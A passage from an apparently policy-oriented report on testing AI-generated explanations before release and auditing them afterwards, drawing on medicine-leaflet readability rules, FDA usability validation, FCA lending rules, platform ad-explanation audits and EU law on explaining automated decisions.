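For a leaflet to pass, 90% of participants must find the information and 90% of those must understand it. That comes to 81% of participants, which the guideline treats as 16 out of 20. Each question must meet this mark separately, so a high score on dosage can't make up for a low one on side effects. Britain's *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* also forbids pooling scores across questions, and requires companies to set their criteria before testing. The Croatian regulator HALMED still tells companies to follow the 2009 guideline in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the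 package leaflet* (2026).

### How much 20 readers can show

Twenty people are enough to expose a bad leaflet, but too few to confirm a good one. If a share p of the public understands a point, the chance that at least 16 of 20 random readers do is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 16 to 20

The table compares this with a test of 100 people that has the same 80% mark.

| Share of the public who understand | Chance of passing with 20 readers | Chance of passing with 100 readers |
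|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 2% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | over 99% |

A warning that three in ten patients misunderstand therefore has about a 24% chance of passing. If a company tested it three times without improving it, the chance of passing at least once would rise to 56%. The guideline may mean that each group of ten has to give at least eight correct answers. That would reduce the 24% to 15%, but a warning that 90% of people understand would then fail about one time in seven.

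Asking many questions partly protects patients, because a leaflet that is confusing throughout will almost certainly fail at least one. Even if 90% of people understood each of 15 points, and their answers were independent, the leaflet would fail at least one question about half the time. The test is most likely to miss a single weak point in an otherwise clear leaflet, and a refusal letter can easily have that kind of fault.

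Companies normally test only one language version and then rely on careful translation. That would be riskier for explanations from a language model, which may write a new text in each language instead of translating an approved one.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats misreading a display as a safety problem, just as it does a loose connector. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers identify critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm, including worse medical care. It also recommends judging mistakes mainly by how severe the harm could be, because nobody knows how likely a mistake is until people try the device.

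In the final test, called human factors validation, at least 15 people from each distinct group of users carry out every critical task. Radiologists and patients would count as separate groups. The FDA wants conditions close to real use:

- Participants use the final design and the final instructions, and nobody tells them to read the instructions.
- They get the same training as real users, with a gap before the test so that they have time to forget some of it.
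- They don't think aloud, because people don't do that in normal use.
- The manufacturer's own employees can't take part, except in rare cases.

Some critical knowledge doesn't show in what people do, so testers also ask questions. Afterwards they interview participants about every error and near miss.

The number 15 comes from an experiment by Faulkner, who had 60 people use one piece of software. Random samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and every sample found at least 90%. That is good evidence that 15 people can find most problems, but it doesn't show how common those problems are. If none of 15 radiologists misreads a heatmap, the true rate of misreading could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

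The FDA doesn't use a numerical pass mark. In an example from its guidance, three participants testing a hypothetical infusion pump start flushing the tube while it is still connected to the patient. The manufacturer interviews them, learns that the options on the screen are confusing, redesigns the screen and tests again. Three wrong answers out of 20 would have passed a leaflet test. The FDA's approach is better when one misreading could kill someone, and it also helps the developer find out what to fix. But somebody has to judge which remaining errors are acceptable, and a company in a hurry has a reason to be lenient.

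The guidance also ranks redesigning the device above adding safeguards such as alerts, and puts written warnings and training last because people forget them or never see them. A manufacturer that responds to errors by rewriting the instructions has to show with new data that the rewrite worked. Likewise, an AI developer whose users misread a chart should try replacing the chart before adding a disclaimer, and should test either remedy.

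The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the core expectations are unchanged. A companion document from May 2026 covers what manufacturers should submit. Lenz's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) points out that it had not always been clear for which types of device manufacturers needed to include these tests.

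The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, has appendices on transparency and usability evaluation. Henry and Forton (2026) call its advice on misuse risks, interface design and validation testing fairly extensive. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how device law and the AI Act apply together. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it recommends designing medical AI around its users and treats transparency as contributing to explainability. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, reports that a provisional EU deal of May 2026 would keep AI-enabled devices in the AI Act's high-risk category.

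Validation shows whether people can use a device without dangerous mistakes, which is a lower standard than showing that it helps. Lunde searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

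### Letters from British financial firms

British lenders have a broader but vaguer duty. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty* requires financial firms, "where appropriate", to test communications before sending them and to monitor their effect afterwards. A firm that finds a problem must investigate and correct it, changing the product or process as well if new wording would not be enough.

Whether testing is appropriate depends on factors such as how important the customer's decision is, how many customers will get the message, whether they are vulnerable, and how much harm a misunderstanding could do. Testing is less appropriate when the message is urgent. An automated refusal letter seems a strong candidate for testing, since thousands of people may get the same wording and some will plan their finances around it.

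The rule specifies no sample size or pass mark, so firms choose their own. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), which draws on a survey of 38 firms and the regulator's supervisory work, describes one firm that tests all its new product communications on vulnerable customers and redrafts them until people correctly recall at least 80% of the key points. That mark resembles the one for leaflets, but a customer can remember a sentence without knowing what to do about it, and an average of 80% can hide one point that nearly everyone gets wrong.

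Other firms did much less. Some had little evidence for the tests they described, and several treated good sales or a lack of complaints as proof that customers understood. An applicant who misreads a refusal letter has no reason to complain about it, so a lack of complaints is especially weak evidence that people understand an explanation.

### Whether testing improves understanding

The evidence that these tests improve comprehension is encouraging but limited. One small firm in the FCA's review showed its renewal letter to a few customers, two of them with impaired sight, who found the layout hard to follow. It added a large-print version, a 100-word summary and clearer next steps. Follow-up calls and a short survey then showed better understanding of excesses and cancellations, and fewer people complained. But the firm had no comparison group, and the regulator was looking for good examples.

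Raynor et al. ran two rounds of reader tests on a plain-language summary of a clinical trial and fixed the problems the tests revealed. The summary improved, but readers still did not consistently understand that one trial's results need to be interpreted alongside those of other trials. Rewording is probably better at fixing a confusing sentence than at changing how people think about evidence. The same may be true of AI explanations. A lender can easily clarify which factor counted against an applicant, but may struggle to convey that the factor could stop mattering next year.

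Compulsory testing has not made medicine leaflets good in general. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that the European Commission still found their language often too complex and their design not always user-friendly, with older people and poor readers worst affected. Part of the problem may be the headings that every leaflet must use. *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*, by Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor, points out that nobody had tested this template with users. The three researchers designed another, based partly on earlier user tests, and people found information more easily with it. Thousands of companies had been testing their text inside a template that made information harder to find. A developer who tests only the wording of a SHAP chart could make the same mistake.

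An FCA experiment on loan advertisements suggests that a release test should measure decisions as well as understanding. *Navigating the disclosure trade-off*, by Sheth, Hayes and colleagues, found that many people assumed the loan with the lower annual percentage rate would cost less in total, even when a longer repayment period made it more expensive. Adding the total amount repayable helped people choose the cheaper loan even if they didn't understand the concepts any better, while adding a text that explained the effect of the repayment period did little to help.

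### A release test for an explanation

Suppose a lender's model recommends refusing certain loans, and a language model writes a paragraph of reasons for the loan officer who makes the final decision. A release test could have seven steps.

1. Name the audience and the task. Here, loan officers accept or overrule a recommendation. If applicants will also read the paragraph, they need a separate test, because their task is different.

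2. List the harmful misreadings, with the most severe first. An officer might assume that the model considered an applicant's savings because the paragraph doesn't mention them. Another might read "limited credit history" as a record of missed payments. Interviews can add others, and each serious one becomes a quiz question or a test case.

3. Collect past cases with known outcomes and plant errors in them. The errors should resemble those the model really makes, and the usual language model should write the explanations for them in the usual way, since a person who knows the answer may write something less convincing. Errors should also be about as common as in real work. In the first fraud trial, a sample with far too much fraud probably lowered the analysts' accuracy.

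4. Assign officers at random to one of four conditions: the application with no AI help, the AI's recommendation alone, the recommendation with the explanation, or the recommendation with a placebo, such as a fluent paragraph that describes the applicant without giving reasons. The recommendations must be identical in the last three. Applicants can't judge a refusal without seeing it, so a test with them would drop the first condition.

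5. Choose the main measure and the pass mark before anyone sees results. For loan officers, the main measure could be the error detection rate, with a limit on how many correct recommendations they may wrongly reject. Time per case matters too. The developer should also decide how to treat people who drop out. The FCA counted missing answers as wrong in its credit experiment, which prevents a confusing explanation from looking better because the confused people left.

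6. Report results separately for groups likely to struggle, such as new staff. For applicants, these would include people who have difficulty with numbers, who are not a small minority. The FCA's 2026 review puts the share of British adults with poor or low financial numeracy at 34%.

7. Release the explanation, revise it or withhold it, according to the rule from step 5.

The pass mark should depend on whether the lender has to give an explanation. This lender doesn't have to show its officers a paragraph, so the paragraph should pass only if it beats the recommendation alone. A paragraph that merely does no harm wastes reading time, as the explanations for the fraud analysts apparently did. It should also beat the placebo, because otherwise a short prompt to look again might work as well. A refused applicant, however, may have a legal right to reasons. In that case the lender can't withhold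 them, so it has to compare several honest versions and send the one that misleads least.

"No significant difference" is a bad pass mark because the easiest way to meet it is to test very few people. For an explanation that only has to be harmless, the developer should set the largest acceptable fall in error detection, say five percentage points, and require the whole 95% confidence interval for the fall to lie below that limit. A small test will then usually fail because its interval is too wide, which gives the developer a reason to run a bigger one.

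When an explanation fails, the developer should find out why before rewriting it, and the quickest way is to interview the people who missed errors. An explanation that is retested enough times may pass by chance, so the developer should report every round and confirm the final version with a new sample of users large enough to be convincing.

### How many people it takes

In the British credit experiment, detection of the ignored income fell from 51% with the data list to 40% with the factor list. With the same 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level as before, and one judgment per person, the sample-size formula for two different rates is

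n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.51 and p₂ = 0.40, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.0121, or about 320 people per condition. Other aims need different numbers:

| What the test has to do | People per condition |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 51% to 40% | 320 |
| The same, allowing for three comparisons | 420 |
| Rule out a fall of more than 10 points, if there is none | 390 |
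| Rule out a fall of more than 5 points, if there is none | 1,570 |
| Detect a 5-point difference, allowing for three comparisons (the FCA's calculation) | 2,215 |

The second row is larger because it uses the 5% level divided by three, as the FCA did to limit false alarms. The FCA also assumed that people would be right half the time. In its pre-test, 87.5% of judgments had been correct, but it expected the main experiment to be harder. The assumption was cautious because results vary most at that rate.

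Twenty people per condition, the sample size of a leaflet test, is far too few for a comparison like this. With error detection near 50%, a test of that size can reliably detect only a gap of about 44 points, and it would miss the 11-point fall about nine times in ten. A developer would therefore learn almost nothing from a result of "no difference".

Asking each person to judge several wrong recommendations helps, but less than recruiting the same number of extra people, because a careless reader tends to be careless every time. If each person judges m wrong recommendations, and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments, the number of people needed is

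n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If we assume ρ is 0.2, having each person make four judgments reduces the number of people needed from 320 to 128. Their 512 judgments provide as much information as one judgment each from 320 people. Twenty judgments each would reduce the number to 77, and no number of judgments would bring it below 64. A pilot can estimate ρ for the real task.

Realistic error rates make this harder. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, an officer has to review about 80 applications to see four errors, which would take over an hour at the fraud analysts' speed. If the developer adds errors to save time, some officers should still review applications at the true error rate, to check that officers are just as watchful when errors are rarer.

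Results for particular groups are less precise than the overall figure. If 34% of the 320 people in each condition have low numeracy, that leaves about 109 per condition, enough to detect a gap of about 19 points. A lender worried about a smaller difference in this group has to recruit more people with low numeracy, because the overall average can be good even when this group does badly.

### Cost, scarce experts and frequent updates

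A large lender can afford to pay the participants. A test of refusal letters with 420 people in each of four conditions (the refusal alone, two versions of the explanation and a placebo) needs about 1,700 people. At the rate Xuan and colleagues paid in their online test of the Explanation Navigator, that would cost a little over $10,000, before platform fees and staff time. Suppose the lender refuses 100,000 people a year and 2% of those refusals are wrong. An explanation that lowers error detection by 11 percentage points would then leave 220 more people a year unaware that they had grounds for a challenge. For a lender with 1,000 refusals a year, the figure would be about two, so it would make more sense for small lenders to share a tested template than for each to run its own experiment.

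Money doesn't help much when there are too few experts. With a team as small as the online retailer's three fraud analysts, each person should work under every condition, in a different order from the others. Several companies or hospitals could also pool their staff. If the sample is still too small for a pass mark, the developer can use the FDA's method of investigating every serious error, but should not then claim that the test showed the explanation improves decisions.

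Cheap screens can save the expensive test for explanations that have a chance of passing:

1. Automated checks reject explanations that misstate a factor or its direction.
2. Ten to 15 interviews reveal common misreadings.
3. A quiz with a few hundred people measures how common they are.
4. The controlled test compares the surviving versions, ideally with real users.

Developers should use the early stages to find definite faults, not to choose the best explanation. Simulated users, quiz scores and ratings have been poor guides to which explanation leads to better decisions, so a developer who keeps only the top scorer at each stage may discard the most useful version. It is safer to drop explanations that are plainly false or widely misread and take two or three different designs into the final test.

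Frequent model updates are the hardest practical problem, since a test that takes two months may be out of date when it ends. Drug and medical device regulations offer partial answers. An EU drug company can sometimes rely on the test of a similar leaflet, such as one for a medicine in the same class with the same safety issues, but a new active substance always requires a new user consultation. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree on a plan for future changes to an AI device when it first applies to sell it. It can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one, but other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

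A developer could write a similar plan for explanations. After each update, software would regenerate the explanations for a fixed set of cases and repeat the automated checks. The developer would run a new test with people after introducing a new format, kind of reason or audience, or after a clear change in the model's errors. The test cases also need updating. A better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so planted errors from last year's model may be much easier to catch than the ones users now face.

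The FDA may rely less on testing before release for devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 and asked for comments by October. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This approach is reasonable for faults that show up quickly in use, but much riskier for a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer, because the people it misleads are the least likely to report it.

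## Finding misleading explanations after release

An explanation that passed its release test can start to mislead people later, for several reasons:

- The model changes. A lender retrains its model, and a standard sentence about short credit histories no longer matches how the model treats them.
- The users or cases change. A lender tests its letters on salaried employees, then starts lending to freelancers, who misread what the letters mean by "income".
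- Readers stop reading. One of the three fraud analysts had given up on explanations that made no sense.
- People use the explanation for something new. Staff might copy a paragraph written for loan officers into a letter to an applicant, who takes it as advice.

Some of the most detailed evidence on live explanations comes from researchers who audited social media platforms from outside. Anyone with an account can see a platform's explanations, but auditors also need a way to find out the real reasons.

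### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

Facebook has offered a "Why am I seeing this ad?" button since 2014. A user who clicks it can't check the answer, because only Facebook and the advertiser know whom the advertiser chose to target. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues got around this by becoming advertisers in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They recruited 35 volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded ads and their explanations, then bought ads aimed at those volunteers. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, which gave them 254 explanations to compare with the settings they had chosen.

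The explanations typically gave one reason, then added that there "may be other reasons", such as the user's age and location. The researchers found two faults:

- In 79 campaigns, they targeted people who had two or three characteristics at once. Every explanation named only one of them.
- In 65 campaigns, they did not specify a location. Every explanation still suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people where the volunteer was.

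These 100% failure rates apply only to campaigns designed to expose the faults. The auditors could not calculate a rate for ordinary ads, because they didn't know what other advertisers had chosen. They also didn't ask the volunteers what conclusions they had drawn from the explanations. They call the invented locations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook had written "may".

Facebook's way of choosing which reason to show was a more serious problem. In 23 campaigns that each targeted two characteristics of the same type, the explanation always named the more common one. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it named video games. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that almost everybody meets, such as using Facebook on a phone.

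Facebook defended its approach by citing research on what users wanted from explanations. According to Quartz, Facebook also said its review process aims to catch malicious advertisers before their ads appear. The Conversation points out that Facebook never claimed its explanations were complete.

In July 2019, 17 months after the audit's publication, Facebook announced more detailed explanations. The Next Web's *Facebook now tells you where brands are getting your ad targeting data* (2019) reports that they would include the interests or categories that had matched a user with an ad, and the source of that information. A Facebook product manager, quoted in Marketing Mag's *Facebook expands transparency tools*, wrote that the old version had given "one or two of the most relevant reasons". This description seems too favorable, because the old system appeared to pick the most common reason.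 The product manager attributed the change to feedback from users, so it is unclear whether the audit contributed.

Facebook also partly corrected a related tool, which lists the advertisers that have uploaded a user's data. Privacy International's *Facebook response on advertising* records that the company agreed to make the list more accurate but took no action to make it complete.

### Explanations that fell behind the system

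Better explanations can go out of date when the system changes. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, studied Facebook after Meta began encouraging advertisers to let its AI choose the audience. They collected 3,868 ads from 201 people and picked out those for local services, such as property listings. For 67% of these, the explanation gave only generic reasons, such as being an adult in the United States.

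Castleman and Korolova had not placed the ads, so they used the ads' content as a clue to why people saw them. Somebody who sees an ad for a nearby clinic was probably not chosen just for being an American adult. The researchers suspect that the explanation accurately reported the advertiser's settings but left out how Meta's AI narrowed the audience, though they could not tell which ads had used AI targeting.

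They also tested whether people could act on what they learned. They asked randomly chosen participants to tell Facebook they wanted to see fewer ads about parenting or weight control. This did not significantly reduce the number of such ads. But only 74 people made this request, and each collected about seven ads a week, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The share of parenting ads fell from 16% to 14% among people who made the request and rose from 13% to 19% among those who did not. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, report a similar problem with TikTok's "Not Interested" button: unwanted topics often return once people stop objecting to them.

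Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026), in *A Year Under the DSA*, traced how Facebook's ad explanations changed between 2017 and 2025, using 38,011 explanations that German users had received. After the 2019 update, the explanations covered more kinds of reasons but became vaguer about where the data came from. From 2023, they separated the advertiser's choices from Facebook's inferences, which made it clearer who was responsible. But they also dropped details such as the employer or education level an advertiser had targeted. A company that checks only whether a redesign fixed the original complaint could miss this kind of loss.

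### YouTube and the public record

Benzaamia and colleagues also compared recent ad explanations on four platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users meaningful information about the main reasons for showing them an ad. Almost all the reasons given on Facebook and Instagram, and 77% of those on X, were specific, such as an age range or a named interest. On YouTube, 98.9% were broad statements such as "Your activity".

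A specific reason can still be false, so the researchers ran a separate accuracy test on YouTube. They set up four new user profiles with different privacy settings and ran the same 60 searches, such as "Rent a car", on each. Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles. The explanations listed search terms as a reason only for the profile with personalisation and search history switched on. For the other three, they listed only "time of day and general location".

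The researchers had not bought these ads, so they inferred that the searches had triggered them. The inference is reasonable because the profiles had no other history, but 11 ads are too few to estimate how often this happens. If the researchers are right, people who had limited how Google used their data got less accurate explanations as a result.

Auditors can also compare the explanations with the record of ads that platforms have to publish. Of the reasons users saw on YouTube, 46.5% were missing from Google's record of the same ads, compared with 28.9% for X. A mismatch means that the explanation or the record is wrong or incomplete, but it does not show which. About five-sixths of Google's missing reasons were of two types, one of which was time of day, that its public record has no field for. Google's explanations may therefore be more accurate than the 46.5% suggests.

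The public record can also be wrong. Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube ad, chose only a location and let Google optimise the audience. Google's record also listed demographic information and contextual signals as choices the advertiser had made.

### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

TikTok began explaining its video recommendations in December 2022, as Dazed reported at the time. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated accounts to audit these explanations. The researchers knew everything these accounts had done on TikTok, so they could recognise a reason that cited something an account had never done.

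TikTok's explanations included "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos recommended to one account that had never posted a comment. This reason was false regardless of how the algorithm worked. The 34% covers only one false reason on one account, so it is not an overall error rate. The audit also found that some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation.

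TikTok could have caught the false reason by automatically checking, before displaying it, whether the user had ever commented. Any company can run this kind of check on every explanation it sends. A lender's software, for example, could block a letter that mentions late payments if the applicant's file contains none.

### How quickly audit findings expire

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier experiments on what influences TikTok's recommendations. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), which used data from real users and from automated accounts from the winter of 2022–23, had found that liking videos and following their creators mattered most. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer had the strongest influence. An explanation that gave following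 as the main reason could therefore have become wrong in about two years.

The algorithm may not have changed as much as this suggests. When the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, so the recommender may never have received them. They also report that the similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had fallen from 35% to 10%. But elsewhere the paper gives 25 to 38% for other accounts that behaved identically, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

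The replication took about nine person-months. Code from the earlier studies was missing or incomplete, TikTok's web pages kept changing, and TikTok banned 20 of the accounts during or after the experiment. The team did not retest TikTok's explanations, so its results can't show whether the false reasons about comments have disappeared. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, a summary from the researchers' institute, recommends continuous audits instead of one-off audits. The company that operates a system can do this with less work than outsiders, because it already has the model and the records.

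### Recomputing the reasons

A lender can take a random sample of its refusal letters, rerun the model version that made each decision, and compare the recomputed reasons with the ones it sent. Suppose it checks 200 letters and finds no mismatch. If a share p of all letters were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

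(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of 200 letters contains no wrong ones, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of wrong letters at about 1.5%. A lender that refuses 100,000 people a year could still be sending up to 1,500 wrong letters a year.

The limit is much weaker for small groups. If 5% of the letters are in Spanish, a sample of 200 will contain about ten, and finding no mistakes in ten letters is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The lender should therefore sample those letters separately. Software can recompute every letter that gives a plain list of factors, so the lender needs a sample only when a person has to compare a written paragraph with the factors.

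Recomputing an explanation often won't expose a faulty explanation method, because the method will usually produce the same result when the lender runs it again. Some of the checks should therefore change the inputs and see whether the decision changes. Recomputing also won't detect when a letter gives the right reasons but still misleads its reader, which can happen.

### Watching how people respond

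The lender can also monitor how often loan officers overrule the AI, but it has to separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. Here is an invented example with 1,000 recommendations before a model update and 1,000 after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overruled | 30 of 950 | 50 of 950 |
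| All recommendations overruled | 6% | 6% |

The overall rate has not changed, but the error detection rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. The new explanations may be more persuasive when the AI is wrong, or the new errors may be harder to spot.

To get these figures, the lender has to know which recommendations were wrong. It eventually learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. Experienced staff could reassess a random sample of refused applications without seeing the AI's recommendations. They would make mistakes too, but they would find some errors that nobody had reported.

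Short comprehension questions can detect new misreadings. After an applicant opens the letter online, the lender could ask one question from its release test, such as whether a higher balance alone would have got them the loan. If the share of wrong answers rises, either the letter or its readers have changed. People who gave up on the letter are unlikely to answer, so the lender should also pay a small random sample of applicants to take part. A right answer still does not show that someone will make a good decision.

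Complaints and appeals are easy to collect, but people who were successfully misled do not complain. Based on the British credit experiment, a lender that switched from the data list to the explanation with the exact rule would receive about 40% fewer challenges to the refusal that ignored a high income, and might conclude that its decisions had improved. Complaints are more useful as leads than as a count, because one applicant who proves that a stated reason was false may have found a fault that affects thousands of letters.

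Where staff don't need an explanation to do their work safely, the operator can withhold it from a random sample of cases. If officers catch the same share of errors without the explanation, it is probably no longer helping, perhaps because they have stopped reading it. Suppose the lender withholds it from 10% of recommendations, 5% of recommendations are wrong, and officers catch about half of the errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of errors caught, the lender needs roughly 220 wrong recommendations without an explanation, or about 44,000 recommendations in total. It would need more if some officers are consistently more careful than others. It also has to know which recommendations were wrong.

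A lender should always give refused applicants reasons, but it can send each applicant one of two honest versions at random and compare what the two groups understand and do.

### Correcting an explanation

Facebook's 2019 announcement described what users would see from then on, but a lender also has to deal with people who have already acted on a false reason. The process below is a proposal rather than an established standard, though the FCA's Consumer Duty requires British firms to investigate and correct communications that fail.

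Suppose the lender updates its model on 1 March. On 10 May, a routine check finds letters stating that a short credit history counted against the applicant, although it had counted in the applicant's favour in the new model. The lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, so it has sent about 19,000 letters since the update.

The lender should already have put one person in charge of these letters, with the power to withdraw them without permission from the team that built the model. That person's first job is to stop the false statement from going out. Restoring the previous letter may not work, because it described the previous model. The lender could restore the previous model along with it, or have staff write the reasons until a new version of the letter is ready.

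To find the people affected, the lender needs a record of each letter's exact text and of everything that produced it:

- the applicant's data and the model version
- the explanation method, its settings and its reference data
- the template, or the language model and prompt

With this record, software can recompute all 19,000 sets of reasons. If 800 letters turned out to be wrong, the lender could not tell which people to contact without it.

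The lender needs to send those people a notice telling them that the earlier reason was false, what the real reason was, and what they can do now. They need it soon, because some of them may be spending months trying to fix something that was never a problem. The lender should test the notice on a few new readers first, since a confusing correction could mislead people again. Any legal duty to report the incident to a regulator is separate from this notice.

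A false reason may have stopped an applicant from challenging the decision, though it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. The lender should therefore restart any time limit for appeals and have a person review the case if the applicant asks. If loan officers saw false reasons too, they may have accepted recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. Other officers should decide those applications again without seeing the first decision or the faulty explanation.

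The lender should also plan to retest explanations with people after changes that appear only in use, such as staff using the letters for a new purpose, a marked change in who applies, or a fall in error detection of more than a set amount. A lender that checks 20 independent signals a month, each at the 5% significance level, should expect about one false alarm a month even if nothing has changed. It can respond to most alarms by checking a larger sample before withdrawing anything. But if the suspected fault could cause serious harm, it should withdraw the explanation before investigating.

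## Legal duties to explain and powers to correct

Laws in the European Union, the United States and Britain require companies to give reasons for some automated decisions, and mostly call for those reasons to be true and understandable. None of the main rules requires companies to test the reasons on the people who receive them. The table compares four sets of rules with a voluntary standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

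| | Must the reasons be true? | Must readers be able to understand them? | Must anyone test them on readers? | Who can order a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes | Yes | No | Data protection authorities, courts |
| EU AI Act (no practical effect yet) | Implied | Yes | No | National authorities, the EU's AI Office |
| US lending law | Yes | Partly | No | Lending regulators, courts |
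| UK data protection law | Implied | Yes | No | The data protection regulator, courts |
| NIST's principles | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody |

British lenders are a partial exception, because the Consumer Duty requires them to test communications where appropriate.

### An explanation that contradicted the score

A woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. But the agency gave CK a score that showed very good credit standing, and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

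CK then spent years trying to get a better explanation. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what happened:

1. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The agency appealed, arguing that the rest was a trade secret.
2. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.
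3. That ruling became final, and CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused on the ground that the agency had already explained enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling.
4. CK sued again. Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert, and in 2022 it sent a list of questions to the EU's Court of Justice.
5. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce.

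The expert thought CK needed, at a minimum, the personal data the agency had used, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

That list would have made the explanation much harder to fake, because an invented formula would have had to fit a year of other people's scores as well as CK's. With the formula alone, she could have checked only that it produced her own score, and a dishonest agency could have invented one that did. But the list would have contained data about the other people, which was one reason the Austrian court asked for guidance.

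### What the Court of Justice required

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a company makes entirely by automated means. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, in an opinion piece written before the EU adopted its AI Act, thought the scales had tilted in favour of one. The Court of Justice has now confirmed that the right exists, and described what it involves:

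- The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A plausible account of how such scores usually work would not be enough.
- The person has to be able to understand the reasons well enough to give their own view and contest the decision.
- Handing over a complex formula does not meet the duty, and neither does describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining.
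- A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

The Court also said that if the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had described to her, the agency must explain to her how it reached the real one and how the two differ.

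However, the Court did not give CK a general right to the material that the expert thought she needed to check the explanation. She is entitled to a true explanation, but will usually need an authority or a court to check whether the one she receives is true. This fits Bordt and colleagues' argument that outsiders cannot detect selective explanations. An authority is much better able to check, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from the company.

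The judgment is less helpful about the form of an explanation. For assessments like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual. But a company often has many correct counterfactuals and could pick the one least likely to cause it trouble. The expert's examples of CK's data were her date of birth, address and sex. If a different address would have got her the contract, knowing this would not help her to reapply, but it could be a strong reason to contest the decision. An authority reviewing a counterfactual should therefore ask what the alternatives were and how the company chose between them.

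Readers can also misunderstand an honest counterfactual, as most people in the Explanation Navigator interviews did. The Court's test of intelligibility is about what the person can understand, but the Court did not require companies to collect evidence of what people understand.

The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, which makes this limit less serious. But a refused applicant may not be covered if a loan officer actually weighed the case and used the score as one piece of evidence among several.

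### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act is meant to cover those applicants too. It puts most of its duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers develop the systems and deployers use them, so a lender that builds its own model is both. The European Commission publishes the amended text online. Five articles matter most for explanations:

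- *Article 13* requires providers to give deployers instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", including any information they need to interpret the system's output.
- *Article 14* requires providers to enable the staff who oversee a system to interpret its output correctly, to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and to overrule it.
- *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system, to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and to tell people that they are subject to its use.
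- *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days at most, investigate them and take corrective action.
- *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

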